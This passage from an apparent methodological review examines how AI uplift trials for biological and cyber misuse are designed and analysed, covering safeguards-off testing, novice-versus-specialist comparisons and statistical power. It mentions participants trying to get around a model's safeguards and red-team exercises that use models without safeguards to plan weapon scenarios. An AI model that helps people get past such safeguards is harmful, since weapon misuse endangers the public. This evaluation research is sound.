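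Researchers therefore need to test the model with its safeguards off to estimate the worst case, and a developer needs the same test to decide whether the model needs safeguards at all. A developer that tested only the protected version and found little uplift could conclude that the safeguards were unnecessary, when they were the reason for the result. Researchers can measure how well the safeguards work by testing both versions side by side. In the invented case, the safeguards remove 12 of the 15 points.

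Even with the classifiers switched off, a model may still decline some requests because of its training, and a participant who gives up after a refusal will lower the estimated uplift. Researchers should count the refusals in the chat logs and report them.

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming safeguards. They took this figure from free-text comments, and someone who didn't mention a difficulty may never have triggered a refusal. The figure also can't be a share of people, because a related figure from the same analysis, 83.1%, doesn't match any whole number out of 57 or fewer. Both figures fit a total of 77, so the unit may be one person's work on one set of tasks. The finding suggests that safeguards seldom hindered participants on these questions, but it doesn't show how well they would block requests for help with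 an actual weapon.

### Models that change during a study

Zhang and colleagues added Claude Opus 4 to the available tools when it came out halfway through their data collection. Only 11% of participants used it, and they found no significant effect on the results. With so few users, the study would probably have missed any effect that wasn't large.

Active Site let its AI arm use any model from three companies, so the available models could change during the trial in the same way. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after at least five of the eight weeks had passed. Even people who switched to it immediately had done most of their sessions with older models. All participants started together, so a new release reached everybody at the same point in the trial, which keeps the comparison between arms fair. But new releases complicate comparisons between tasks, because participants tended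 to reach the later tasks in the later weeks, and a better result on those tasks could come from a better model.

Researchers who keep one version of a model throughout a study know exactly what they tested, but that model may be out of use by the time they publish. If they let versions change, participants use AI much as people outside the study do, but the estimate averages over several models. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs the fixed version. A government that wants to know what novices can do with AI in a given year may learn more from a study with changing versions, if the researchers log which model each person used and when.

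Researchers face a similar choice over whether to offer several companies' models. Attackers could compare one model's answer with another's, so a study that allows this is closer to the worst case, but it can't isolate what any one company's model contributed. Having several models also doesn't always help novices, who may have no way of knowing which one to believe. When models gave different answers in Zhang and colleagues' study, about half of the cases included some expression of uncertainty.

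### Teaching people to use AI

Active Site gave everyone a four-hour course on language models, so its result is an estimate for people with that much instruction. A person planning misuse might have used chatbots every day for years. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had more practice. The group ranged from students to expert red teamers, who look for weaknesses in AI systems, and a few had tested language models or written prompts for work. This difference in experience may explain some of the contrast between the two studies, although neither tested it directly.

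The evidence within Active Site's trial is inconclusive. The benefit of AI for cell culture didn't differ significantly between people with more and less experience of language models (P = 0.12). Heavier users in the AI arm didn't do significantly better than lighter ones either. The estimated odds of success were 1.39 times as high for a given increase in use, but the interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, which leaves room for a sizeable benefit or a moderate harm. Participants also chose how much to use the AI, and those who were stuck may have typed the most.

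A cleaner test would add a second AI arm whose members could consult a coach who is an expert in language models but knows no biology. If that arm did much better than the ordinary AI arm, the ordinary arm's result would be too low to use as a worst-case estimate. The coach would have to avoid helping with the biology, which the specialists at Los Alamos could not be expected to do.

### When the model does better alone

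The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model can do and what its users get out of it. On Zhang and colleagues' laboratory research test, for example, models alone scored about 0.61 and novices using them scored 0.42, so the novices would have done better by copying the model's answer.

A simple formula shows how this can happen. Let m be the share of questions the model gets right and h the share the novice gets right alone. If the novice follows the model on a fraction f of questions, chosen without regard to whether it is right, the expected score is

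f·m + (1 − f)·h

With m = 50%, h = 10% and f = 0.5, the novice scores 30%, a large uplift but still well below the model's score. Following the model every time raises the score only to 50%. To beat the model, a person has to notice when it is wrong, or choose the right answer when several models disagree.

Zhang and colleagues found signs of both patterns. Greater deference to the models was associated with higher scores, which suggests that people who overruled a model were often mistaken. On Humanity's Last Exam, however, novices with AI outscored even the best model alone, perhaps because they could compare several models, though leaked questions may also have helped. On the human pathogens test they matched the average model almost exactly. Part of the gap on other tests may arise because participants had to choose a model before anyone could see which scored highest, and some of the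 available models were weaker.

Participants in these tests seem to have lost marks mostly through their choice of model and of when to trust it. "Poor prompting" doesn't fully explain the gap, because they had the full text of each question and could have given it to the model. Lab work poses a different difficulty because participants don't start with a complete question. A novice whose cells are dying may not know which detail matters, and the model can advise only on what the novice mentions. Active Site's participants did try, sending an average of 23 prompts a day, and 60% of them uploaded images.

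### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

Many readers took Active Site's result as evidence that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. If that fully explained the result, better chatbots would make little difference.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, challenged this reading. Their team, from SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the AI arm's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, focusing on molecular cloning. In this task, participants had to choose suitable pieces of DNA from a set of 17, choose a method for joining them, and then join them by hand. The choices require only analysis, so a good model should be able to make them.

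By Active Site's original count, 56 of the 60 people in the AI arm who requested materials had asked for the correct ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, which seemed to put the blame on their hands. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including wrong ones. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people had used in their last attempt, they got a different picture:

| AI arm, molecular cloning | People | Share of previous row |
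|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the arm | 77 | |
| Requested any materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

So 31 of the 60 people could not have succeeded, however skilled they were. Of the 29 who could, 41% did, compared with the 21% implied by the original count. Roughly half of the people failed to get the design right, and somewhat more than half of the rest failed to carry it out, so the two steps were about equally big obstacles.

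The notebooks show what people did, and the transcripts are needed to connect that to what the chatbots told them. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Active Site had reported the same problem in its own paper, writing that models "frequently generated incorrect sequences and reagents". The models may not be to blame for all 31 failures, because some people probably misread or ignored good advice.

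If all 60 had received and followed correct advice, and had been as capable at the bench as the 29, about 25 would have succeeded, or 32% of the arm instead of 16%. The published results imply that 14 of 76 people in the internet arm (18%) succeeded at cloning, so correct advice could have turned a deficit of about 3 points into an advantage of about 14. This estimate is generous, because the people who got the design right were probably more careful in general.

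Wrong advice can explain the lack of difference between the arms only if it led the AI arm into mistakes that the internet arm did not also make. People in the internet arm had no chatbot to mislead them, but they chose from the same 17 pieces and could choose badly on their own. Active Site found that the two arms requested correct materials at similar rates, but it used the original count, which Rodriguez and colleagues have shown to be too lenient. Applying the stricter count to the internet arm's notebooks would show whether the chatbots made people's choices better, worse or no different.

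In its summary, Active Site attributes the low success rates to difficult tasks, a compressed timetable and inexperienced participants. These are good reasons for both arms to fail often, but they don't by themselves explain why the arm with AI failed about as often as the arm without it.

There is some evidence that lack of manual skill was not the main limit on what AI could add. Cell culture takes weeks of careful sterile handling, while the critical step in cloning is analysis. If manual skill were the main limit, AI should have helped least with cell culture. Instead, it seems to have helped most there, and Active Site reports that participants got usable step-by-step instructions for that task. In cloning, the models made mistakes in the analysis, and the success rate showed no sign of a benefit. Wrong advice explains this pattern better than lack of manual skill does, although the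 comparison covers only two tasks and the gain in cell culture narrowly missed statistical significance.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that basic laboratory skill is a weak barrier in any case. They separate manual techniques, which they say take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, from expert judgement, which they say takes years. They point to the 7,500 students, some still at school, who enter a yearly competition in engineering biological systems. But these students chose the subject and usually have teachers and team-mates. The article also estimates that learning to run a whole procedure in order and recognise common failures takes weeks to months, so an eight-week trial would end before many novices had learned to do it. Jia and colleagues work for an organisation that campaigns on biological risk, and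 their article argues for a position. Their distinction is still useful, because "tacit knowledge" otherwise covers both holding a pipette and diagnosing a failure that nobody has described before.

Poor prompting and model error are hard to separate. Rodriguez and colleagues expected a model to choose the right DNA pieces only "if provided sufficient context", so vague questions may have caused many of the wrong answers. They also report that the models of mid-2025 handled low-quality prompts much worse than those of 2026, and made several serious mistakes that the newer models no longer make. If so, the same novices asking the same clumsy questions would now get better advice. They might not succeed more often, though, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable design still failed.

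A new trial could separate the explanations by adding an arm that gets internet access and a design checked by a specialist. If people in that arm succeed much more often than those in the internet-only arm, the design was holding novices back, and a model that produces a correct design could provide real uplift. If they do only slightly better, the obstacle is the physical work. Including an arm with current AI models in the same trial would show how much of the possible benefit those models deliver.

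## Do novices and specialists gain the same from AI?

A chatbot can give a novice far more new information than it can give a specialist, who has already read the papers and made the usual mistakes. But the novice is worse at using it. She may leave out an important detail when she asks for help, and she has little way of telling a good answer from a wrong one that is confidently worded. A specialist asks better questions and catches more errors.

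These advantages can cancel out. Suppose that on a test, novices without AI get 10% of the questions right and specialists get 50%. When specialists use the model, it answers 60% correctly and they fix a quarter of its errors, which brings their score to 70%. Novices phrase their questions so badly that the model gets only 30% right, and they accept all its answers. Both groups gain 20 percentage points. If the next model answers badly phrased questions as accurately as well-phrased ones, novices rise to 60%, a gain of 50 points, while specialists stay at 70%. Rodriguez and colleagues reported roughly this kind of improvement between the models of mid-2025 and those of 2026, so a finding about who gains more can go out of date quickly.

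Users' impressions are unreliable here, as they were in METR's study of programmers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes an exercise in which more than a dozen experts tested how much the model could help someone develop a biological or chemical weapon. Several of them independently concluded that it helped most in areas the user knew least about. One expert warned that this might be partly an illusion, because people also find it hardest to notice errors outside their own field, a difficulty novices have with every answer.

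### The choice of scale

Suppose AI raises novices' success rate from 5% to 20% and specialists' from 60% to 80%. Which group gains more depends on how researchers express the gain:

| | Novices | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Success without AI | 5% | 60% |
| Success with AI | 20% | 80% |
| Risk ratio | 4 | 1.33 |
| Risk difference | 15 points | 20 points |
| Reduction in failures | 16% | 50% |

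From the same results, a journalist could truthfully report either that AI quadruples novices' success rate and raises specialists' by only a third, or that it halves specialists' failure rate and barely reduces novices'. For judging misuse, the difference in percentage points is usually more helpful than these ratios, because it gives the number of extra successes per hundred attempts.

The difficulty of the task matters as much as the scale. A floor effect occurs when a task is so hard that most people fail even with help, and a ceiling effect occurs when it is so easy that most people succeed without help. In the next made-up example, AI triples everyone's odds of success, and both groups attempt an easy task and a hard one.

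| Task | Group | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Novices | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| Easy | Specialists | 95% | 98.3% | 3.3 points |
| Hard | Novices | 5% | 13.6% | 8.6 points |
| Hard | Specialists | 50% | 75% | 25 points |

Researchers who used only the easy task would conclude that AI mainly helps novices, while those who used only the hard task would conclude that it mainly helps specialists. A study comparing the two groups needs tasks of several difficulties, or a score that gives credit for partial success. It should also report all four success rates so readers can calculate the gain on whichever scale they need.

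### Biologists and students with GPT-4

At least two studies have tested both novices and specialists, both published in 2024 and using models that are now long out of date. The first, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), tested 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use both the internet and GPT-4. Everyone attempted five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and biosecurity experts marked the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model.

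| Average gain with GPT-4 (points out of 10) | Biologists | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

Access to GPT-4 did not make either group faster, and innovation scores were low with and without it. OpenAI reported that none of the differences was statistically significant, but that result depends on how it corrected for testing many outcomes.

The biologists' measured gain in accuracy was more than three times the students', but the two groups used different models. The biologists had a research-only version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version, which refused some of them. OpenAI observed that participants with the standard version spent a lot of time trying to get around its safeguards. A text search found refusals or technical errors in about 10% of the students' conversations and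 1% of the biologists'.

The versions differed in other ways too. In one example, the research version listed 18 items where the standard one listed 10, and a longer list is likely to raise a score for completeness. The groups also differed in their experience with AI. About half the students used language models every day, but very few of the biologists did. So the extra 0.63 points of accuracy could come from the biologists' knowledge, from the version they used, or from chance.

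The marking scheme may also have hidden some of the students' gains. A participant who missed an early step in one part of a task got no credit for the more advanced steps in that part. If GPT-4 helped a student with the advanced steps but not the early one, her score would not show it. This floor effect would probably affect students more than biologists.

Random assignment within each group still makes each gain a fair estimate of what that group got from its own version. To compare the gains, OpenAI would have had to give both groups the same version, or split each group's AI users between the two versions. It gave the research version only to vetted biologists, for good security reasons, and declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the groups, a caution that a reader who sees only the two averages could easily miss.

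### Hackers and their colleagues with Llama 3

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), the other early study, tested skill in attacking computers. Its 62 participants were employees of Meta, which had developed the model under test, Llama 3 405B. Half were experts in offensive security and half were technical staff without that background. Everyone spent an hour trying to take over a practice computer with only a search engine, then an hour on a different practice computer with the search engine and the model. Both groups used a version of the model without moderation, so this study avoids the main flaw in OpenAI's comparison.

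The researchers divided the task into four phases and checked each person's record to see which they had completed. The 31 novices completed 32 phases in the first hour and 39 in the second, an increase of 22%. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model than without it. Neither change was statistically significant (P = 0.34 for novices and 0.75 for experts), and no novice completed all four phases in either hour.

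Because everyone worked without the model first, these changes combine its effect with that of an hour's practice on a similar problem. The novices gained seven phases in total, fewer than one for every four people, and if practice alone produced that gain, the model contributed nothing.

The order also confounds the comparison between the groups, because practice probably doesn't help them equally. Novices may learn a lot from their first attempt, while professionals learn little. Novices would then improve and professionals would not, even if the model were useless to both. Wan and colleagues found this same pattern. Other effects of going second work in the opposite direction. Some sessions overran, so people may have felt rushed in the second hour. One participant was reluctant to interrupt the model's long answers because he thought the observers wanted to see them in full.

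The researchers did randomise which practice computer each person attacked first, so a difference in difficulty between the two should not have biased the result. They acknowledge the fixed-order problem in their paper and conclude that the data can't show whether the novices improved because of the model, chance or bias.

The novices liked the model more than the experts did. Of the 31 in each group, 22 novices and 17 experts said they had learned faster with it. One expert complained that it slowed the work by giving more help than needed, and another thought it was good at weighing possible next steps but poor at finding specific ways in. However, participants' opinions of the model had almost no relation to how much time it saved them (correlations below 0.2).

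### Trained biologists in 2026

Anthropic reports more recent evidence in the Mythos Preview card. Biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in biological weapons or biodefence, had 16 working hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders used a 96-point rubric that included 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

| Group | Number | Average critical failures |
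|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Anthropic reports that the biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the internet-only comparison group, which had six people. The earlier trial had its own control group of 11. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 critical failures would be a notable result, and no group came near that.

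The result suggests that a strong model can help trained scientists with written work outside their own speciality, but Anthropic does not mention random assignment, so the groups may have differed in ability from the start. The biologists with Opus 4.6 made more critical failures on average than those with the older Opus 4.5, which is a reason for caution about small gaps between groups of ten, though the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may have helped. Anthropic says that the Mythos Preview group used a version without safeguards, but doesn't say whether the Opus 4.6 group did. If Opus 4.6 refused some requests, part of the gap of 2.3 failures comes from those refusals.

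Because a single critical failure makes a protocol unworkable, pass-or-fail scoring would have given every participant zero and shown no benefit from any model. Anthropic counted the failures instead, and so could see an improvement even though it had not yet produced a workable protocol. A risk assessment should include both the improvement and the lack of a workable protocol.

Mythos Preview had about as few critical failures working alone as it did working with a biologist. If specialists' main advantage is that they can judge and direct the model, the biologists working with it should have had fewer failures than the model alone. But the model had extra tools when it worked alone, there were only five runs, and these biologists were not specialists in recovering viruses. The trial also included no novices, so it can't show which group gains more. To find out, Anthropic would have to give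 novices the same task, with and without the same model.

Anthropic calls a further exercise in the card an uplift trial, but it had no control group. Such an exercise can reveal a dangerous plan but can't measure uplift. Ten PhD-level biologists used Mythos Preview for up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. External experts judged how much the model had helped and whether each plan would work. They rated no plan as both greatly helped by the model and likely to succeed. Some of the experts noticed that the model had developed unworkable ideas from the biologists without questioning them.

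### Did novices with AI beat the experts?

Zhang and colleagues' finding that novices with language models outscored experts on three of four biology tests is easily misread as evidence that novices gain more. The virology scores show what is missing:

| Virology test | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Experts | 0.22 | Not tested |

The experts' gain from AI would be the difference between the two cells in the bottom row, but one of those cells is empty. Experts would have gained more points than the novices if they had scored 0.60 with AI, and far fewer if they had scored 0.25.

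The comparison of novices with AI and experts without it is also uneven. Zhang and colleagues gave novices up to an hour and a half for each question on this test, three to six times as long as the experts had. Researchers can't randomly assign expertise, so the groups will always differ in age, training and much else. But researchers could at least have given both groups the same questions, time and incentives, and randomly assigned AI access within each group.

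Chance may also explain some of the novices' lead. The study design implies roughly 60 virology answers from novices with AI. At a score of 0.28, the standard error is about 0.06, the same size as their lead over the experts. Novices led 0.41 to 0.31 on the human pathogens test, and experts led 0.33 to 0.25 on the molecular biology test. Those gaps could also be due to chance, because novices with AI gave only about 40 answers on each test. The novices' own gain on the virology test is more than three standard errors, so it is much less likely to be due to chance.

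A safer reading is that AI brought these novices to about the level of an expert working quickly without AI. That result is still important for anyone worried that chatbots can replace expert advice, but only for the kind of advice a written test can measure.

### Who counts as a specialist?

Researchers draw the line between novices and specialists in very different places.

| Study | Novices | Specialists |
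|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Students with at least one university biology course | Biologists with a doctorate and professional laboratory experience |
| Wan and colleagues | Technical staff who could use a Linux terminal | Staff with experience of professional or competitive hacking |
| Anthropic | None | PhD-level biologists without weapons or biodefence experience |
| Zhang and colleagues | People with little or no experience of complex biological experiments | Experts tested separately, without AI |
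| Active Site | People with at most two weeks' practice in the main techniques | None |

The students in OpenAI's study were older and better educated than OpenAI had expected, with a median age of 25, and some might have been too experienced for Active Site's trial. Meta's "novices" knew enough about computers to count as experts in most offices. A doctorate is also a rough measure of expertise, because a biologist who has spent ten years studying plant cells may know little about recovering a virus.

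Most of these studies also relied on what people reported about themselves. Suppose a share m of each group really belongs in the other. The measured difference between the groups' gains is then

(1 − 2m) × the true difference

If researchers misclassify 20% of each group, a true difference of 10 points will appear as 6. A short practical test before random assignment would classify people more accurately than a certificate. Researchers could also use its scores to plot the gain from AI against skill, without dividing people into two groups.

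Active Site looked for moderators (traits that change the size of an effect) in its laboratory trial and found no subgroup in which AI's effect was clearly different. This doesn't show that expertise is unimportant, because everyone in the trial was new to the laboratory and even the most experienced participants were far from being specialists. A trial also needs far more people to detect a difference between two groups' gains than to detect either gain alone.

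Even a clear difference between novices and specialists would not prove that expertise caused it, because specialists may also be older, more careful or less used to chatbots, as the biologists in OpenAI's study were. Researchers can reduce this problem by recording participants' AI experience and comparing novices and specialists with similar amounts.

### Stand-ins for attackers

In studies of misuse, both novices and specialists are substitutes for real attackers. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that attackers usually can't be recruited, so researchers use students, professionals or experts, whose motives and constraints are different. Cost also limits whom they can recruit. One interviewee who was studying legal work recruited law students because lawyers' time was too expensive.

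Screening can make participants even less like the attackers they stand in for. OpenAI accepted only US citizens and permanent residents who passed a criminal background check and signed a confidentiality agreement. This screening is a sensible precaution in a study of biological threats, but it excludes some of the people who most resemble the target population. Meta used only its own full-time employees. Of its 141 volunteers, 97 were eligible and 62 completed both hours, and those who stayed may have been keener or less busy that week than the others.

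A real attacker's effort is probably the hardest thing to imitate in a study. OpenAI's participants had five hours, but the median participant in each group finished in just over three, and only two of the 100 ran out of time. Someone planning a real attack would presumably have used the remaining time to check the answers, then continued the next day. The effect on measured uplift is unclear, because a more determined person would also do better without AI. Researchers can partly test this by paying some participants in both arms for good results and checking whether the gain from AI changes.

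OpenAI tested individuals, partly because individuals have carried out biological attacks, but attackers may also work in teams. One specialist on a team might check the model's advice for several novices, so the team's gain could differ from that of novices or specialists tested alone.

### Whose uplift matters more?

Some researchers think that uplift to specialists matters more for catastrophic risk, because a catastrophe requires someone to complete a long and difficult project. Suppose every step of the project has to succeed. AI raises a novice's chance at each step from 30% to 50%, and a specialist's from 80% to 90%. If the steps are independent, the gains in the chance of finishing are:

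| Number of steps | Novice's gain | Specialist's gain | Novice attempts that match one specialist attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 10 points | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.9 points | 26 points | 9 |
| 10 | 0.1 points | 24 points | 249 |

A study of a single step would show the novice gaining twice as much as the specialist. Over ten steps, the specialist gains about 249 times as much as the novice, because even with AI the novice almost always fails at least one step. This is a good reason not to rank the two groups by their gains on short tasks.

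The usual reply is that novices far outnumber specialists. There may well be more than 249 untrained people for every specialist in a given field, and Zhang and colleagues argue that AI is enlarging the pool of people with enough rare knowledge to attempt something harmful. But the last column is a count of attempts, so the comparison depends on how many people in each group would try, which nobody knows well. OpenAI found that detailed, dangerous information was already easier to find online than it had expected, but noted that bioterrorism has been rare. This suggests that something else, such as a lack of laboratory access or practical skill, is holding people back. If a specialist could already finish the project without AI, giving them AI also adds no counterfactual risk, except perhaps by letting them finish sooner.

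The two sides disagree most about what AI will do for the novice. The table assumes that AI improves on the skill a person already has. If a model instead gave anyone a 90% chance of success at each step, a novice's chance of finishing ten steps would rise from almost nothing to 35%. That gain is larger than the specialist's 24 points, and since there are more novices than specialists, novices would account for most of the total gain. The poor results of Active Site's novices suggest that the models of mid-2025 were far from giving novices this much help in a laboratory.

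Anthropic's safety thresholds also distinguish between known and new dangers. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, but in the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it judged that the model did not cross the threshold for new ones. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help attackers with ample resources. Such attackers could hire specialists, so even a large trial with novices can't rule out that danger. Comparing specialists with and without the model would test it most directly. In Anthropic's April trial, 12 specialists had the model and 6 did not.

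## How many participants are needed, and what does a null result rule out?

A trial as small as Anthropic's can detect only a very large effect. To avoid this, researchers calculate in advance how many participants they need, based on how large an effect they want to detect and how often they are willing to miss it. Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists.

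With p₀ again the success rate without AI and p₁ the rate with it, the number of people needed in each arm is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here z₁ is the number of standard errors by which the arms must differ for the result to count as significant, and z₂ is the number of additional standard errors needed for the desired power. z₁ is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test, which can detect only a benefit from AI, and z₂ is 1.282 for 90% power.

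Active Site planned its laboratory trial on the assumption that 18.8% of novices would complete all three core tasks with the internet alone and 40.4% with AI as well. Those rates give

n = 2.927² × (0.153 + 0.241) / 0.216² ≈ 72

A common variant of the formula, which calculates the significance threshold as if both arms had the same success rate, gives 75, the figure in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The team aimed for 160 people to allow for dropout, and enrolled 153.

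### Fewer successes than planned

The calculation was sound, but the assumed success rates were badly wrong.

| Task | Without AI: assumed | Without AI: observed | With AI: assumed | With AI: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55.3% | 58% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18.4% | 85.5% | 15.6% |
| Virus production | 42% | 11.8% | 63% | 18.2% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

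The team's prediction was close for cell culture without AI, but it predicted about three times as many successes at cloning as there were. It also expected AI to help most with cloning and least with cell culture. In fact, the AI arm did slightly worse than the control arm at cloning, and AI probably helped most with cell culture.

A trial needs more participants when success rates are low, because most people in both arms fail and their results reveal little about the difference between the arms. If AI doubles the success rate, a trial with 90% power needs about 95 people per arm when 18.8% succeed without AI, 350 when 6.6% do, and 1,240 when 2% do.

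Given the internet arm's 6.6% success rate, the team calculated afterwards that the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 (a success rate of about 12.3% with AI) and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3 (about 17.4%). The trial would therefore probably have missed a near-doubling of the success rate.

Detecting that rise to 12.3% with 90% power would have taken about 450 people per arm. At the trial's average cost of roughly $12,400 per participant, 900 people would cost about $11 million. The actual cost would probably be lower, because METR describes most of the costs as fixed.

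### Forecasts and pilots

Experts did not know the success rates either. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a Forecasting Research Institute survey that asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the trial's results. The median forecast was a success rate of 12% without AI and 27% with it.

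Active Site first approached the institute in August 2025, when the trial was already running, so the forecasts came too late to influence its size. The formula shows what a team would have done if it had believed them:

| Source of the rates | Without AI | With AI | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site's plan | 18.8% | 40.4% | 75 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 115 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 280 |
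| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 385 |

The virologists were the most optimistic about novices, but they expected AI to add only 10 percentage points, so a trial based on their forecast would need the most participants. The superforecasters came closest to the actual results, though Parry and colleagues warn that differences between groups this small are noisy.

Since informed people can disagree by a factor of three about how large a trial should be, researchers should measure the control group's success rate in a pilot. Even a small pilot can show that the assumed rate is far off. Suppose ten novices had tried only the cloning task, under the trial's conditions. If the assumed success rate of 58.5% had been right, the chance of two or fewer succeeding would have been less than 2%. At the observed rate of 18.4%, it would have been about 73%. Active Site did run pilot tests, but they made the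 tasks look easier than they turned out to be. The team now suggests larger pilots, or longer trials that give participants more time to finish.

Recruiting in waves also offers some protection. After the first wave, researchers can check the combined success rate of both arms, without learning which arm did better, and enlarge later waves if that rate is low. Active Site couldn't do this because all its participants started together.

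### "No significant difference" does not mean "no uplift"

A study has a null result when it finds no statistically significant difference. This can mean that AI made no difference, or that the trial was too small to detect the difference it made. The P value alone can't distinguish these cases, but the confidence interval helps.

Active Site's risk ratio for completing all three core tasks was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are reasonably compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters, having no effect, or multiplying the rate by two and a half. Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. If two more people in the AI arm had succeeded, that arm would have had the higher success rate.

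An ordinary significance test assumes that AI adds nothing unless the data give strong enough evidence to reject that assumption. Scarce data usually don't, so if a developer treated a null result as proof of safety, the easiest way to get one would be to run a small trial.

A safety claim needs the reverse test. Researchers first name a margin, the smallest uplift that would worry them, then assume the uplift is at least that large and look for evidence against this. They can claim that the uplift is below the margin only if the upper end of the confidence interval is below it. Medical researchers use the same method, called a non-inferiority test, to show that a new drug is not worse than an old one by more than a stated amount. A small trial usually fails to establish safety under this test, which is the right outcome when little is known.

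If the margin for Active Site's trial had been a risk ratio of 2, meaning that AI doubles the success rate, the trial would not have shown that the uplift was acceptably small, because the upper end of its interval was 2.62. With a margin of 3, it would have shown this. But Active Site did not register a margin, and a margin chosen after seeing the result cannot test whether the uplift was acceptably small.

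The margin should specify whether it is a percentage-point difference or a ratio. The trial's upper limit was 6.9 percentage points for the difference and 2.62 for the ratio. Multiplying the internet arm's 6.6% by 2.62 gives about 17%, a rise of nearly 11 points. The two limits differ because the interval for the ratio also allows for a true rate without AI below 6.6%. The METR account gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift that future trials might find. Active Site's interval excludes a gain of that size, at least for these tasks, participants and mid-2025 models.

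Ruling out smaller effects takes many more people. Suppose 6.6% of participants succeed without AI and AI adds nothing. To have a 90% chance that the upper end of the 95% interval for the uplift falls below 10 percentage points, a trial needs roughly 130 people per arm. For the same chance of falling below 5 points, it needs about 520 per arm, or about 1,640 if AI actually adds 2 points.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests that researchers who expect little or no effect consider equivalence testing, a related method that checks for effects in both directions. The paper does not recommend a margin, which would have to depend on how much harm a given uplift could cause.

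### Pooling the five tasks

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, but the trial recorded successes and failures on five tasks for each of 153 people. Active Site combined these results in a hierarchical Bayesian model. In simplified form, for person i and task j,

log odds of success = aⱼ + uᵢ + bⱼ × AIᵢ

where aⱼ is how easy the task is, uᵢ is the person's ability, and AIᵢ is 1 for people in the AI arm and 0 for everyone else. The effect of AI on the task is bⱼ.

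The model treats the five effects as related but not identical. If AI appears to help with most tasks, the model raises its estimate for the others, and it makes the largest adjustments where the data are weakest. This method, called partial pooling, is a compromise between analysing each task alone, which wastes information, and assuming that AI has the same effect on all of them.

Including each person's ability makes sense because people who succeeded at one task were more likely to succeed at another. Five of the nine people in the internet arm who produced the virus also succeeded at cloning, compared with nine of the other 67.

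| What was estimated | Source | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing all three core tasks | Observed success rates | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| The core task sequence | Hierarchical model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical, unobserved task | Hierarchical model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The first and last intervals both end at 2.62 by coincidence. The first is a confidence interval for completing three particular tasks, based on nine successes. The last is a credible interval, the range that contains the true ratio with 95% probability if the statistical model and its starting assumptions are right. It applies to one hypothetical task of the same general kind, for which the model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps.

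The upper limit on AI's effect can be higher for a whole project than for a single task. If AI raised the success rate on each of three independent tasks by a factor of 1.42, it would raise the chance of completing all three by a factor of 1.42³, or about 2.9. The increase would be smaller if the same people tended to succeed at every task, as they did here.

The estimate for the core sequence moved from below 1 to above 1 because the model used results from other tasks, including the encouraging ones for cell culture. Whether readers should accept the higher estimate depends on how similar they think the tasks are. If chatbots are good at explaining cell culture and bad at designing DNA, success in cell culture is weak evidence about DNA design.

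Active Site also chose the model after seeing the data. It compared four versions by how well each predicted results left out when fitting it, which is fairer than choosing the version with the most interesting answer. Versions that included personal ability predicted much better than those without it (scores of about −310 and −364, where higher is better). Pooling the effects of AI improved the score by only about 2 points, so the data provide little evidence about whether pooling was justified. All four versions gave broadly similar overall estimates, though their estimates for individual tasks differed. The estimate of 1.42 is reasonable for planning the next trial, but it is weaker evidence than the same figure from an analysis planned in advance.

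### Counting how far people got

Researchers can also learn more from the same participants by recording how far each one got. Active Site registered a milestone, or partial success, for each task. The AI arm reached it more often in cell culture (75.3% against 64.5%), cloning (28.6% against 23.7%) and RNA measurement (18.2% against 9.2%). None of these differences was statistically significant. The milestones came so late in each task that most people who struggled never reached them, which limited how much information they could add.

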